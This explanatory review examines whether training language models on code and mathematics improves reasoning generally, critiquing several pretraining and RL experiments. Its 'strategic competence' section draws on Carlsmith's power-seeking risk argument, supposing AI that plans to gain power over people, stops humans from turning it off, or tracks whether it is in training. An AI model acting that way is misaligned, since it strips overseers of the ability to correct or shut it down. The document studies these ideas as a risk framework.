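# Does training AI on code and mathematics improve reasoning in general?

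## What transfer means and how it is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and the companies that build them include a great deal of code and mathematics in that text. They do so partly because businesses pay for software and for help in writing it, and partly because answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program against tests or compare a number with the known answer, so nobody has to grade the model's work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the same ease of checking to explain why mathematics became a popular stand-in for reasoning as a whole.

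Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task that comes from training on another. It can be negative. For example, a model trained on mathematics might get better at algebra but worse at conversation. Many people in the field have assumed that training on code, in particular, improves models' reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called this a "popular yet unverified hypothesis".

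If training a model for paid work in code and mathematics also makes it better at planning and strategy, developers can't sell a strong coding model without also making it good at strategy, even if they don't want to. If transfer is narrow, developers have to train for strategy deliberately and can choose not to.

Researchers call tasks of the kind a model was trained on "in-domain" and all others "out-of-domain", but they draw the line in different places. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model by reinforcement learning on questions from two English mathematics collections and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including Chinese mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts all mathematics as in-domain for a model trained on mathematics, and fields such as code, law and medicine as out-of-domain. A better score on a Chinese arithmetic test would therefore count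 as transfer under the first definition but not the second. Psychologists' older terms, "near transfer" and "far transfer", avoid some of this problem by treating distance from the training as a matter of degree. Near transfer is to tasks that share a lot with the training, and far transfer is to tasks that share little.

Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess. Judgments of other shapes improved less than judgments of the practised shape, and they concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have "identical elements". Eighty years later, *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (Pea and Kurland, 1984) tested the claim that children who explored Logo, a simple programming language, would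 pick up general habits of thought such as planning. Children in a Manhattan school were asked to find the shortest route for a list of classroom chores. After about 30 hours of Logo, the programmers planned no better than their schoolmates. A second study used a task built to resemble programming, in which children gave commands to a robot, and again found no advantage. Pea and Kurland mostly blamed teaching that left children to discover the lessons for themselves. Their groups were also small, so they could have missed a modest benefit. In the first study the younger Logo children averaged 86 on their last plan against 67 for the comparison group, but with eight children on each side the difference was not statistically significant. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 105 studies and found an average benefit of 0.49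 standard deviations, with a strong effect for near transfer (0.75) and a moderate one for far transfer. Learning to program therefore does seem to transfer in people, and more to tasks that resemble programming.

### The stages of training

Training a language model starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer breaks text and code into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next more probable. The resulting base model has learned a lot, but it only continues text, so when given an exam question it may answer it or write more exam questions.

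Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. The model still predicts tokens, but it now trains on questions paired with good answers and learns to reproduce those answers. For mathematics, the answers normally include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to the result. People or a stronger model can write these answers. Huan and colleagues had a larger model write solutions and kept only those that ended in the right answer.

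In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts instead of copying supplied solutions. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the passing ones more probable. The checker needs only the final answer or, for code, a set of tests, so the method suits mathematics and programming well but not questions such as whether a negotiating strategy was wise. Developers can skip some training stages. Huan and colleagues, for example, ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model.

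### One update, with numbers

Most of the RLVR experiments on transfer use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO and used a second neural network to score the answers. Later work often replaces this network with an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise.

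For example, a model might answer 17 × 24 eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. If two attempts end in 408, which is correct, and six end in something else, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25.

The method then needs the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Each correct answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The squares of these eight distances add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers. Dividing by seven, as statisticians often do with samples, would give 0.463.)

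Every answer now gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, for a correct answer and −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, for a wrong one. The eight advantages sum to zero, so an answer earns credit only if it scores above the average of the model's eight attempts at the same question.

The update makes the tokens in the two correct answers more probable and those in the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages. A limit called clipping keeps each step small. If the limit is 20%, then once a token in a correct answer has become 1.2 times as probable as before, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting from a fixed earlier copy of itself, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many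 implementations drop this penalty.

Two features of the arithmetic matter for transfer. First, the model learns nothing from a question when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. Second, questions just short of those extremes get extra weight. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions among the method's biases.

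In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The check covers only the final result, so it doesn't separate the step that solved the problem from a lucky guess, a habit of rereading the question, or the phrase that introduces the final answer. Training strengthens any of these that appear more often in correct attempts. Some might help with a legal question, but others have nothing to do with reasoning.

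### What can raise a score

Suppose a model does better on a law exam after training only on mathematics. It may have learned to do something it could not do before in any reasonable number of tries, such as keeping track of a rule with several exceptions.

Another is elicitation, in which the model could already reason through such a case but seldom did, and the training made it do so reliably. The worked example above is a small example of elicitation, since the model had to produce 408 by itself before the update could make that answer more likely. Researchers dispute whether thousands of such steps can add up to an ability that the base model lacked.

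A model may also score higher because it has learned to answer in the form the test expects, which is a format effect. Scoring programs often look for a letter after the word "Answer", or a number in a box, and give zero to a model that reasons correctly but keeps writing until it runs out of space. When a model practices mathematics with an automatic checker, it loses credit for these same faults, so the practice can raise its score on a law exam without changing how well it reasons about law.

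A result in Huan and colleagues' study looks suspicious for this reason. Their base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, a set of planning problems in ordinary language. After training on mathematics alone, by three different recipes, it scored between 65 and 69. It is hard to believe that mathematics practice made the model six times better at planning, and odd that three recipes with very different results elsewhere produced such similar scores here. Both would be explained if the base model often failed to give its answer in the required form, but this is a guess, because the published scores don't separate planning errors from formatting errors.

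Researchers can check for format effects by showing the base model a few worked examples of the format before the test, or by regrading its answers by hand. To check for elicitation, they can sample many answers per question, because an ability the model already had should show up in some of them. They can also train a comparison model whose reward never depends on being right. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes mathematics training of this sort, which uses the form and length of an answer as the signal instead of the known solution. If such a model gains as much on the law exam as the one trained on correct answers, the gain didn't depend on rewarding correctness.

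In practice, it matters less to a developer whether training taught a model a new skill or elicited one it already had, because a model that plans well is useful either way. A format effect is different because it changes the model's score without changing its ability.

### What a controlled test needs

The easy way to study transfer is to download finished models and compare each with the model it was built from. Hu and colleagues did this for 18 models, but they acknowledge that the models were trained on different mixtures of data, with different algorithms and settings. A gain in medicine might therefore come from the mathematics data, from medical text in the mixture, or from a better algorithm or settings.

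They also ran their own experiment, which is a good example of a controlled test. They trained three copies of one starting model with GRPO, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on knowledge-heavy questions from other subjects. Each copy made a single pass through 40,000 problems with the same settings, so only the subject varied. To keep the subjects separate, they used another language model to remove mathematics and coding questions from the third set. They also removed overlap between the training problems and the test questions, since a model that has seen a test question may remember the answer, which could be mistaken for transfer.

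Even in this experiment, equal numbers of problems don't necessarily mean equal amounts of training, because a model may write much longer answers to some kinds of problem than to others. The starting model was also a small one that had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger system. It could already follow instructions, which makes format effects less likely. But it may also have gained some general benefit from reasoning practice before the experiment began, and the experiment would not detect that benefit.

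Matching is harder in pretraining because code has to replace other training data. To distinguish the benefit of code from the benefit of more training, *DeepSeekMath* trained one copy of a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then trained both on the same mathematics.

### Strategic competence

Even far transfer to a law exam is well short of strategic competence, which is the ability to make and carry out long plans in a world containing other agents, using an accurate picture of one's own situation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) defines two terms that this idea builds on. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives, and then acts on those plans. It has "strategic awareness" if those models represent with reasonable accuracy what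 would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and whether it uses that knowledge in its plans.

Strategic competence requires more than this in some ways and less in others. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner even if it plans only a single action, whereas strategic competence requires long plans in settings where other agents may get in the way. But the system's understanding of its own situation need not be about power. It also includes plainer facts, such as that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists knowledge of these facts as a precondition in its restatement of Carlsmith's argument.

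Carlsmith gives two examples of systems that fall short. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans many moves ahead against an opponent, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning unless it produces the plan to advance some objective of its own.

Most tests in the transfer literature fall well short of this standard. Hu and colleagues used 16 benchmarks: four of mathematics, seven of coding, and five covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. None requires a long plan or involves another agent. ACPBench tests planning through questions and answers, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of a plan that goes wrong. SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software projects, comes closer because the model must carry out its own plan over many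 steps, but it involves no rivals. Games against opponents include rivals but usually leave out the wider world, as Go does. Two tests come closer still: Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private before they move, and a simulated business that a model has to run for months among suppliers and competitors, although a model could do well at either without knowing whether it was in training or in use.

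## Training language models with and without code

In December 2022 Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot published an online essay, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, about why the later models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series could do so much more than the first ones. They suspected that code in the training data was at least partly responsible. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), Fu and his co-authors credited code with chain-of-thought reasoning, the use of information from far back in a text, and "complex reasoning".

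Other early evidence pointed the same way. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, cite a 2022 paper by Aman Madaan and colleagues as evidence that code helps with commonsense reasoning. In that paper, models pretrained on code, such as OpenAI's Codex, did better on ProPara, a test about texts that describe processes, than models trained mainly on ordinary language.

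### Comparing finished models

Neither observation shows that code was the cause, because OpenAI disclosed too little about its training data for outsiders to tell what else changed between its models. Open models allow a somewhat better comparison. Meta, for instance, made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code, so the two should differ only in that extra training. But more training of any kind might have improved the model. Comparing two models also can't show how much code is best, because it covers only two amounts.

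Kim and colleagues used such pairs to study entity tracking, which means following what happens to the things mentioned in a text. A model reads what seven boxes contain, followed by up to twelve changes, such as moving a map from one box to another. It must then state what each box holds. The skill matters for planning because a planner has to know how things will stand after each step.

With 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Llama 2 got 33% of the boxes right and Code Llama got 55%, compared with 21% for random guessing. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters improved from 23% to 54% after 2 trillion tokens of further training on code. Other pairs differed less. The largest Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, scored 62% without the extra code and 70% with it, and Google's Gemma gained only three points.

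To limit format effects, Kim and colleagues used software that let the models write only answers in the right format. This alone raised the largest Llama 2 model's score from 55% to 62%, about as much as the extra training on code added.

Some of the remaining gain may come from elicitation. Meta also released a chat version of the smallest Llama 2, tuned to follow instructions. It scored 41%, compared with 21% for the base model and 32% for Code Llama, so the base model could probably track boxes better than its score suggested. At 13 billion parameters, however, the chat version scored only 38%, far below Code Llama's 55%, so this kind of elicitation probably doesn't explain the whole gain at that size.

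Further training on mathematics did little to improve entity tracking. It added two or three points to the scores of models that had already trained on a lot of code, and tuning the Mistral model on mathematics problems lowered its score from 46% to 38%. These results don't prove that code is better than mathematics for entity tracking, because the Mistral model was tuned on only 1.5 gigabytes of problems, while Code Llama trained on 500 billion tokens.

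The study's main weakness is that it had no version of Llama 2 trained on 500 billion extra tokens of ordinary text, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from code. Results from finished models also conflict. Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose work Petty and colleagues review, compared such models on tasks borrowed from cognitive psychology and concluded that code didn't help.

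### The PanGu experiment

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training the models themselves. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with code and compared it with an existing model trained without it. The existing model came from PanGu, a family of Chinese language models trained only on text. The new model, CodePanGu, was the same size, 2.6 billion parameters, and was trained on similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python code.

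CodePanGu scored higher on all four of the reasoning tests that didn't involve code. Scores rose from 36.4% to 40.9% on logic, from 27.0% to 28.7% on questions from China's judicial examination, from 45.9% to 46.1% on science, and from 32.2% to 36.1% on analogies. CodePanGu also beat a PanGu model five times its size on all of these except logic. Format effects are unlikely to explain the gains, because the models didn't have to write anything. The researchers put each possible answer into a sentence and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

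Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning, but their scores only weakly support this. The science gain is negligible. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and CodePanGu got one more right.

Petty and colleagues found a more basic flaw. CodePanGu was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the PanGu models on about 26.5 billion. These counts aren't strictly comparable, since CodePanGu divided text using a vocabulary of 130,044 tokens and PanGu one of 40,000, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. The extra training could have produced the higher scores even if the added material had been ordinary text. The models also differed in some design details and training settings.

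Later results in the same study weaken the conclusion further. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned both of the smaller models on the same instructions, some of which involved code. Afterwards the two tied on logic, and CodePanGu was one point ahead on law but about 1.5 points behind on both science and analogies. It was still far ahead at writing programs. If code in pretraining had made CodePanGu better at reasoning in general, the benefit should have remained after fine-tuning.

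### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

Petty and colleagues trained small models, with 374 million parameters, from scratch and varied the amount of code in the training data. They trained five models on each mixture of text and code, each from a different random starting point, to distinguish the effect of code from chance. The text came from a cleaned collection of English web pages, and the code came from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

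They describe each mixture by a number m, the share of code in the training data:

code tokens = m × total tokens

language tokens = (1 − m) × total tokens

The competitive design keeps the total at 132 billion tokens and varies m, the proportion of code, from 0 to 0.9. At m = 0.3, for example, a model trains on 39.6 billion tokens of code and 92.4 billion of English. Every model gets the same amount of training, so differences between models must come from the data. But a model that does worse with more code may do so because it trained on too little English.

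The additive design deals with this by holding English at 132 billion tokens and putting code on top:

total tokens = language tokens ÷ (1 − m)

At m = 0.3, the total is 132 ÷ 0.7, or about 189 billion tokens, of which about 57 billion are code. The total grows quickly as m rises (90% code would need 1,320 billion tokens), so Petty and colleagues stopped at 50%, where it is 264 billion. These models were all trained on the same amount of English, but those with more code also had more training overall. For comparison, the researchers built English-only datasets with the same totals. They could then compare a model trained on 132 billion tokens of English and 132 billion of code with one trained on 264 billion tokens of English, a comparison that Kim and colleagues lacked.

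The first group of tests measured whether a model could combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS, the model learns to turn sentences into logical formulas. Given "A hedgehog ate the cake", it must write a formula that marks the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. Some test sentences use a known word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as a subject when it appeared only as an object in training. The harder ones put a known structure in a new place, for example by attaching "on the mat" to the subject when such phrases were attached only to objects in training. COGS-vf has the same sentences with simpler formulas. In the third test, English Passivization, the model turns active sentences into passive ones, so its answers are in ordinary English. The researchers fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it.

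A broader test used BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, but left out the tasks about code. The models were given no practice on these tasks and no worked examples.

Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of results, relating the score to the share of code in the training data. The table gives the scores that these lines predict when none of the data is code and when half of it is.

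| Task | Competitive: no code → half code | Additive: no code → half code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COGS-vf, new structures | 19% → 26% | 16% → 24% |
| Five-digit arithmetic | 25% → 31% | 19% → 39% |
| One-digit arithmetic | 38% → 41% | 37% → 46% |
| English Passivization | 89% → 69% | 78% → 64% |
| Common Morpheme | 36% → 32% | 35% → 32% |
| General Knowledge | 25% → 20% | 24% → 19% |
| Fantasy Reasoning | 55% → 53% | 56% → 53% |

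These figures are rough. The two designs share the same models at 0% code, so their lines should start at the same point, but for English Passivization one starts at 89% and the other at 78%. A straight line therefore fits at least one of the two sets of results badly.

The gain on COGS-vf is the best evidence in the study that code helped with something other than code. More English didn't have the same effect, since at 264 billion tokens of training the fitted lines give 24% for the half-code models and 15% for the English-only ones. On the original COGS, which has more complicated formulas, all the models scored close to zero on new structures.

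Formulas look like code, so a model used to code might write fewer broken ones. Petty and colleagues tested whether this explained the benefit by counting the outputs with matching brackets. More code made little difference to that count in most cases and sometimes lowered it. They concluded that the models had become better at working out which word plays which role. But matching brackets is a crude test of a formula, and code might have improved the form of the answers in ways it would miss.

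Arithmetic scores also improved, with larger gains for longer numbers. In the competitive design, scores rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the data and then tended to fall. The gains in the additive design were much larger, but some of that may come from the extra training, and the researchers give no fitted lines for English-only models on arithmetic to compare against. Numbers and bracketed expressions are common in code, so these gains look more like near transfer than far transfer.

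Code made the models worse at tasks that depend on English. The clearest loss was on English Passivization, where the lines give 64% for the half-code models in the additive design and 82% for English-only models with equal training. So code helped models recombine familiar pieces when the answer was a formula but made them worse at it when the answer was an English sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that code teaches a general skill of combining things.

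Common Morpheme asks for the shared meaning of a group of related words ("fire", for words such as "pyre" and "pyrotechnics"), and General Knowledge includes questions such as how many legs a horse has. Scores on both fell even in the additive design, which added code without removing any English. Petty and colleagues suggest that a larger proportion of code weakens the model's learned tendency to look for the patterns of human language. A small model may also lack the capacity to store everything it reads, in which case a larger model would lose less. Fantasy Reasoning, which asks yes-or-no questions about imaginary situations, provides little evidence either way because all of the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

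To see whether code helped overall, the researchers fitted a line relating score to code percentage for each BigBench task. They then shuffled the code percentages within each task, which removes any real connection between code and score, and fitted the lines again. If code had no effect, the slopes from the real and shuffled data should look alike.

For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the average slope was not significantly higher than expected by chance. The slopes were more spread out, however (p = 0.0002, meaning that chance would produce such a difference about twice in 10,000 tries), and the tasks that benefited most had steeper slopes than chance would explain (p = 0.006). Petty and colleagues write that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, which is more than their test supports. The test shows that code changes results on unrelated tasks and improves some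 of them a lot, but not that it improves a typical task.

### How much code, and when

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. The study, from the AI developer Cohere, first appeared in August 2024. It involved 64 training runs on models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. The tests included 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, such as answering questions and completing sentences, and two of world knowledge.

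In one experiment, which resembled the competitive design, the researchers trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. The model with 25% code scored highest on reasoning, a relative gain of 3.4% over the model without code (for example, 51.7 instead of 50). Reasoning scores stayed fairly steady until code reached 75% and then dropped sharply. The model trained only on code did 18.3% worse than the one trained only on text.

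World knowledge got worse with every increase in code. It was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. This agrees with the General Knowledge result of Petty and colleagues, and is to be expected when code replaces the text that contains the facts. The reasoning gain is less certain, because there was only one model at each percentage. With a difference as small as 3.4%, a different mixture might have come first in a second run.

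The figure that Aryabumi and colleagues feature in their summary, an 8.2% relative gain in reasoning, comes from a different experiment. It compared four models of 470 million parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens:

- The first trained only on text.
- The second trained on half text and half code throughout, and did 3.2% better than the first at reasoning.
- The third began with the half-and-half mixture and then switched to text with 10% code. It did 8.2% better.
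- The fourth began with nothing but code, then made the same switch, and did 8.8% better.

By the end of training, code made up 50% of the data the second model had seen and about 55% of the fourth's. Despite these similar amounts, the benefit over the text-only model was almost three times as large when the code came first, so timing seems to matter more than amount. But none of the four models was trained on text alone in two phases, so the experiment can't rule out that switching phases helped regardless of what came before the switch.

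The third model was also 4.1% better than the text-only one at world knowledge, even though about 30% of its training data was code. The published percentages for the fourth model conflict. Its gap with the third model in one passage implies that it was about 14% worse than the text-only model, while figures in another passage imply that it roughly matched the text-only model. It is therefore unclear whether the fourth model, which had the best reasoning score, was worse at world knowledge than the text-only model.

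In another comparison, the third model received a short final stage of training on 40 billion tokens from higher-quality sources. When 20% of those tokens were code, reasoning rose by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning didn't improve and world knowledge rose by 3.1%. Both versions started from the same model and received the same amount of extra training, so this is good evidence that code helped at that stage.

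Aryabumi and colleagues also had another language model judge answers to 200 open-ended requests unrelated to code. The second and fourth models each won more often than they lost against the text-only model, by 6.6 percentage points, or about 13 answers. That is a small margin for a claim about the general quality of a model's writing.

In this study, "code" includes markup, such as HTML, which describes the layout of web pages, and Markdown, which programmers use for formatted notes. Markup made up 20% of the code that the fourth model trained on first. Markup files are often mostly ordinary prose, with symbols marking headings and links, so some of what the model learned from "code" may have come from English explanations. The programs that Petty and colleagues used also contain English, in the comments that programmers leave for one another.

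### What small models could not settle

These experiments showed that training on code can improve or worsen a model's performance on tasks that involve no code, even when the amount of training is the same. The evidence for better reasoning in ordinary language is weaker than the evidence for better work with formulas and arithmetic, and it depends a lot on when the code is introduced during training.

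The results may not apply to commercial models. The largest model pretrained for any of the three experiments had 2.8 billion parameters, and the longest runs used a little over 400 billion tokens, compared with 10 trillion in an experiment from 2026. Aryabumi and colleagues found similar patterns at both of their model sizes, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes their view that the findings "should hold true for larger model sizes and token budgets". But in the comparisons they report at the larger size, every model had code in its training. Those comparisons show that the order of training still mattered, but not how a text-only model of that size would have done.

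Small models also limit what researchers can test. For their 470-million-parameter models, Aryabumi and colleagues kept only the benchmarks on which every model beat random guessing, which excluded the harder ones. Petty and colleagues note that their models were too small to study abilities such as following instructions, and that they didn't examine how code in pretraining interacts with later training. Commercial models go through extensive later training, and in the PanGu experiment the benefit of code on general reasoning mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

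None of the three training experiments tested long-range planning or included a task with an opponent. The boxes test is the closest any of this work comes, because making a plan involves following a series of changes. Some of the largest gains were on that test, but the models that made them had also received hundreds of billions of tokens of extra training.

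## Which parts of code data help other reasoning

The code in the earlier experiments was mixed with English, in markup and comments, so any benefit to reasoning could have come from the programs or from the English. To try to separate the two, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, pretrained models with and without plain programs, and kept text that mixes code with explanation in the training data for both.

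### Removing only the programs

The researchers collected about 10 trillion tokens and sorted them into seven groups: web pages, code, "Code-NL", mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. "Code" included only standalone functions and scripts, mostly from GitHub, with comments removed. "Code-NL" (code and natural language) included sources that mix code with prose, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and Markdown documents. A function that calculates compound interest would count as code if it came from a program repository, and as Code-NL if it came from a personal finance tutorial.

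The main model was a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks (here 64) and sends each token through only a few of them. Zhao and colleagues trained one version on all seven groups, one without the code and one without the mathematics. Every version trained on the same number of tokens, so when they removed a group, they increased all the others in proportion.

The results are relative changes, so a fall of 22.64% means, for example, a score of 38.7 instead of 50. As expected, the model trained with code was much better at programming, but its average score on mathematics was 14.38% lower than that of the model trained without code. The harder the mathematics test, the worse it did by comparison. It scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 22.64% lower on MATH, which uses competition problems, and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench, which is harder still. It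 also scored slightly lower on two tests of common sense, by 2.11% on PIQA and 2.39% on HellaSwag.

Mathematics data raised scores on programming problems from the contest site CodeForces by 37.11%, and on LiveCodeBench, a similar test, by 11.26%. But it lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a short program will do.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that programs by themselves don't improve reasoning in general. They think earlier studies found a benefit because those studies also counted mixed material, such as Markdown and HTML, as code.

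### The effect of extra mathematics

Some of the loss in mathematics may come from training on less mathematics rather than from any effect of code on reasoning. Suppose that code makes up 20% of the training data and mathematics 10%. If code is removed and every other group grows by a quarter to replace it, mathematics rises to 12.5%. The model without code then trains on 25% more mathematics, and would probably do better on mathematics tests even if code had no effect on reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that using more of a fixed budget for code leaves less for mathematics, which lowers mathematics scores.

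The amount of mathematics in the training data did affect scores. In a 32-expert version of the model, removing the mathematics data cut the overall mathematics score from 36.2 to 17.7. To isolate the effect of code, the researchers would have had to keep the amount of mathematics constant and replace the programs with ordinary text, much as *DeepSeekMath* did with a small model. The CruxEval result has the same problem, because the model without mathematics trained on more code.

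The experiment still counts against a strong form of transfer. If models learned a general reasoning skill from programs that helped a lot in mathematics, the gain would have made up for the mathematics data that the programs displaced, and it didn't. A developer with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off whatever its cause.

The size of the trade-off is unclear. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, two mixtures of experts and two "dense" models, which use the whole network for every token. They describe the results as consistent with those of the main model, but the individual scores often aren't. For the main model, the table shows the change in score. For the others, it shows the score without the data in question, followed by the score with it. Zhao and colleagues tested the other models on a 500-question version of MATH.

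| Data added and test | Main model | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5 billion parameters | Dense, 1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, on MATH | −22.64% | 33.6 → 26.4 | 27.0 → 24.0 | 45.4 → 38.0 | 25.6 → 22.8 |
| Code, on OlympiadBench | −47.16% | 9.3 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 15.6 | 0.6 → 4.2 |
| Mathematics, on CodeForces | +37.11% | 3.9 → 5.6 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 5.9 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
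| Mathematics, on CruxEval | −17.30% | 21.1 → 24.8 | 14.3 → 19.1 | 34.9 → 35.9 | 11.9 → 13.4 |

Only the MATH result holds in all five models. On OlympiadBench and CruxEval, the other four models' scores all changed in the opposite direction to the main model's. Scores on OlympiadBench and CodeForces were also so low that a few questions could produce a large percentage change.

Code lowered the overall mathematics scores of three of these models by 3% to 6%. The published totals imply a 20% loss for the smallest model, but averaging its individual test scores gives about 5%. A typical loss of around 5% is small enough that the extra mathematics could explain all of it, although nobody has tested whether it does.

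The experiment also can't show that mixed material is what helps, because Zhao and colleagues kept Code-NL in every version. Their explanation of the earlier results is plausible, but they would need to remove Code-NL to test it.

Two further limits concern the training. The models probably trained on only part of the ten-trillion-token collection. The published settings list 24,000 updates of 2,048 sequences each, so covering the whole collection once would take sequences of about 200,000 tokens, far longer than is usual in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models straight after pretraining, without the reinforcement learning that commercial models go through. Code might make a model easier to train with reinforcement learning even if it doesn't raise scores beforehand.

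### Mathematics that looks like code

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed which mathematics was in the training data but kept the amount the same. They trained a simple text classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, then ran it on the mathematics data, where it picked out texts laid out somewhat like code. They call these texts "cognitive scaffolds" because they think the texts help a model learn by showing the intermediate steps of an argument.

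One of their examples asks for all integers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution is organized under numbered headings. If d is the divisor, n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by d, so n⁵ can be replaced by n². The problem is then to find when d divides 2n² + 1. Subtracting 2d reduces this to finding when d divides 2n + 1, and only a few integers are small enough for that to be possible.

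The average mathematics score rose by 17.56% when the mixture contained more of this material. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K. Programming scores fell by only about 1%. The total amount of mathematics didn't change, so extra mathematics can't explain the gain. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one with code.

It is less clear that the visible steps were responsible. The selected texts were more than five times as long as the original mathematics data, but their derivations had only about 30% more steps (4.4 on average, compared with 3.4). They were also heavily indented, while the original texts had almost no indentation. Long texts may contain harder problems, and practice on harder problems would also explain why scores rose on the hard tests and fell on the easy one. In any case, the data and the tests were both mathematical,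 so the gain doesn't show that reasoning improved in other subjects. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same data could help with tasks such as designing experiments, but they didn't test this.

### Damaging the code on purpose

Another way to find out what matters in code is to change one property at a time. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with supervised fine-tuning in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write programs in ten languages in answer to 120,000 requests. They then made 13 altered versions of this dataset and fine-tuned models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters on them, running 3,331 experiments in all.

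To check whether code helped at all, they first compared each of 14 starting models with copies fine-tuned on code, on ordinary language, and on an equal mixture of the two. Either the code copy or the mixed copy came first on 86% of the tests of mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of the tests of language and general knowledge. The 64% is weak evidence, because one of those two copies would come first about half the time if the kind of data made no difference, or two thirds of the time if any fine-tuning was better than none. The code and language datasets also differed in the requests they contained, not only in whether the answers were programs.

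The comparisons between versions of the same code are more informative. Some of the changes affected the words in a program but left its arrangement alone:

- Variable names became labels such as "var_4".
- Keywords such as "if" became nonsense words or words from other human languages.
- Comments disappeared, moved to the wrong place, or gave way to false ones about subjects such as astrology and baking.

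The researchers also changed how the program was arranged. They removed all spaces and line breaks, or translated the program into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), an invented programming language, a flowchart, or a numbered list of instructions in plain English.

Almost every change made the models worse than those trained on the original code. Changes to the code's structure did more damage than changes to its words, especially on mathematics and code, and the difference tended to be greater in larger models. Misleading comments did surprisingly little harm. Models can apparently learn from a program even when the English around it is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations supply most of the benefit.

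But outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as runnable code, and sometimes better, even though both were much shorter. Both still show the program's loops and branches. The numbered instructions, which gave the same steps in the same order but without symbols or indentation, generally produced the worst results.

Explained steps may still be useful despite this result. The instructions described how to write a program ("Define a function named..."), whereas a worked solution shows how someone got from a question to an answer. The fine-tuned models had also already seen a lot of code in pretraining, so a dataset that looks like familiar code may be better at eliciting what they learned there. In that case, the experiment measures familiarity as well as usefulness.

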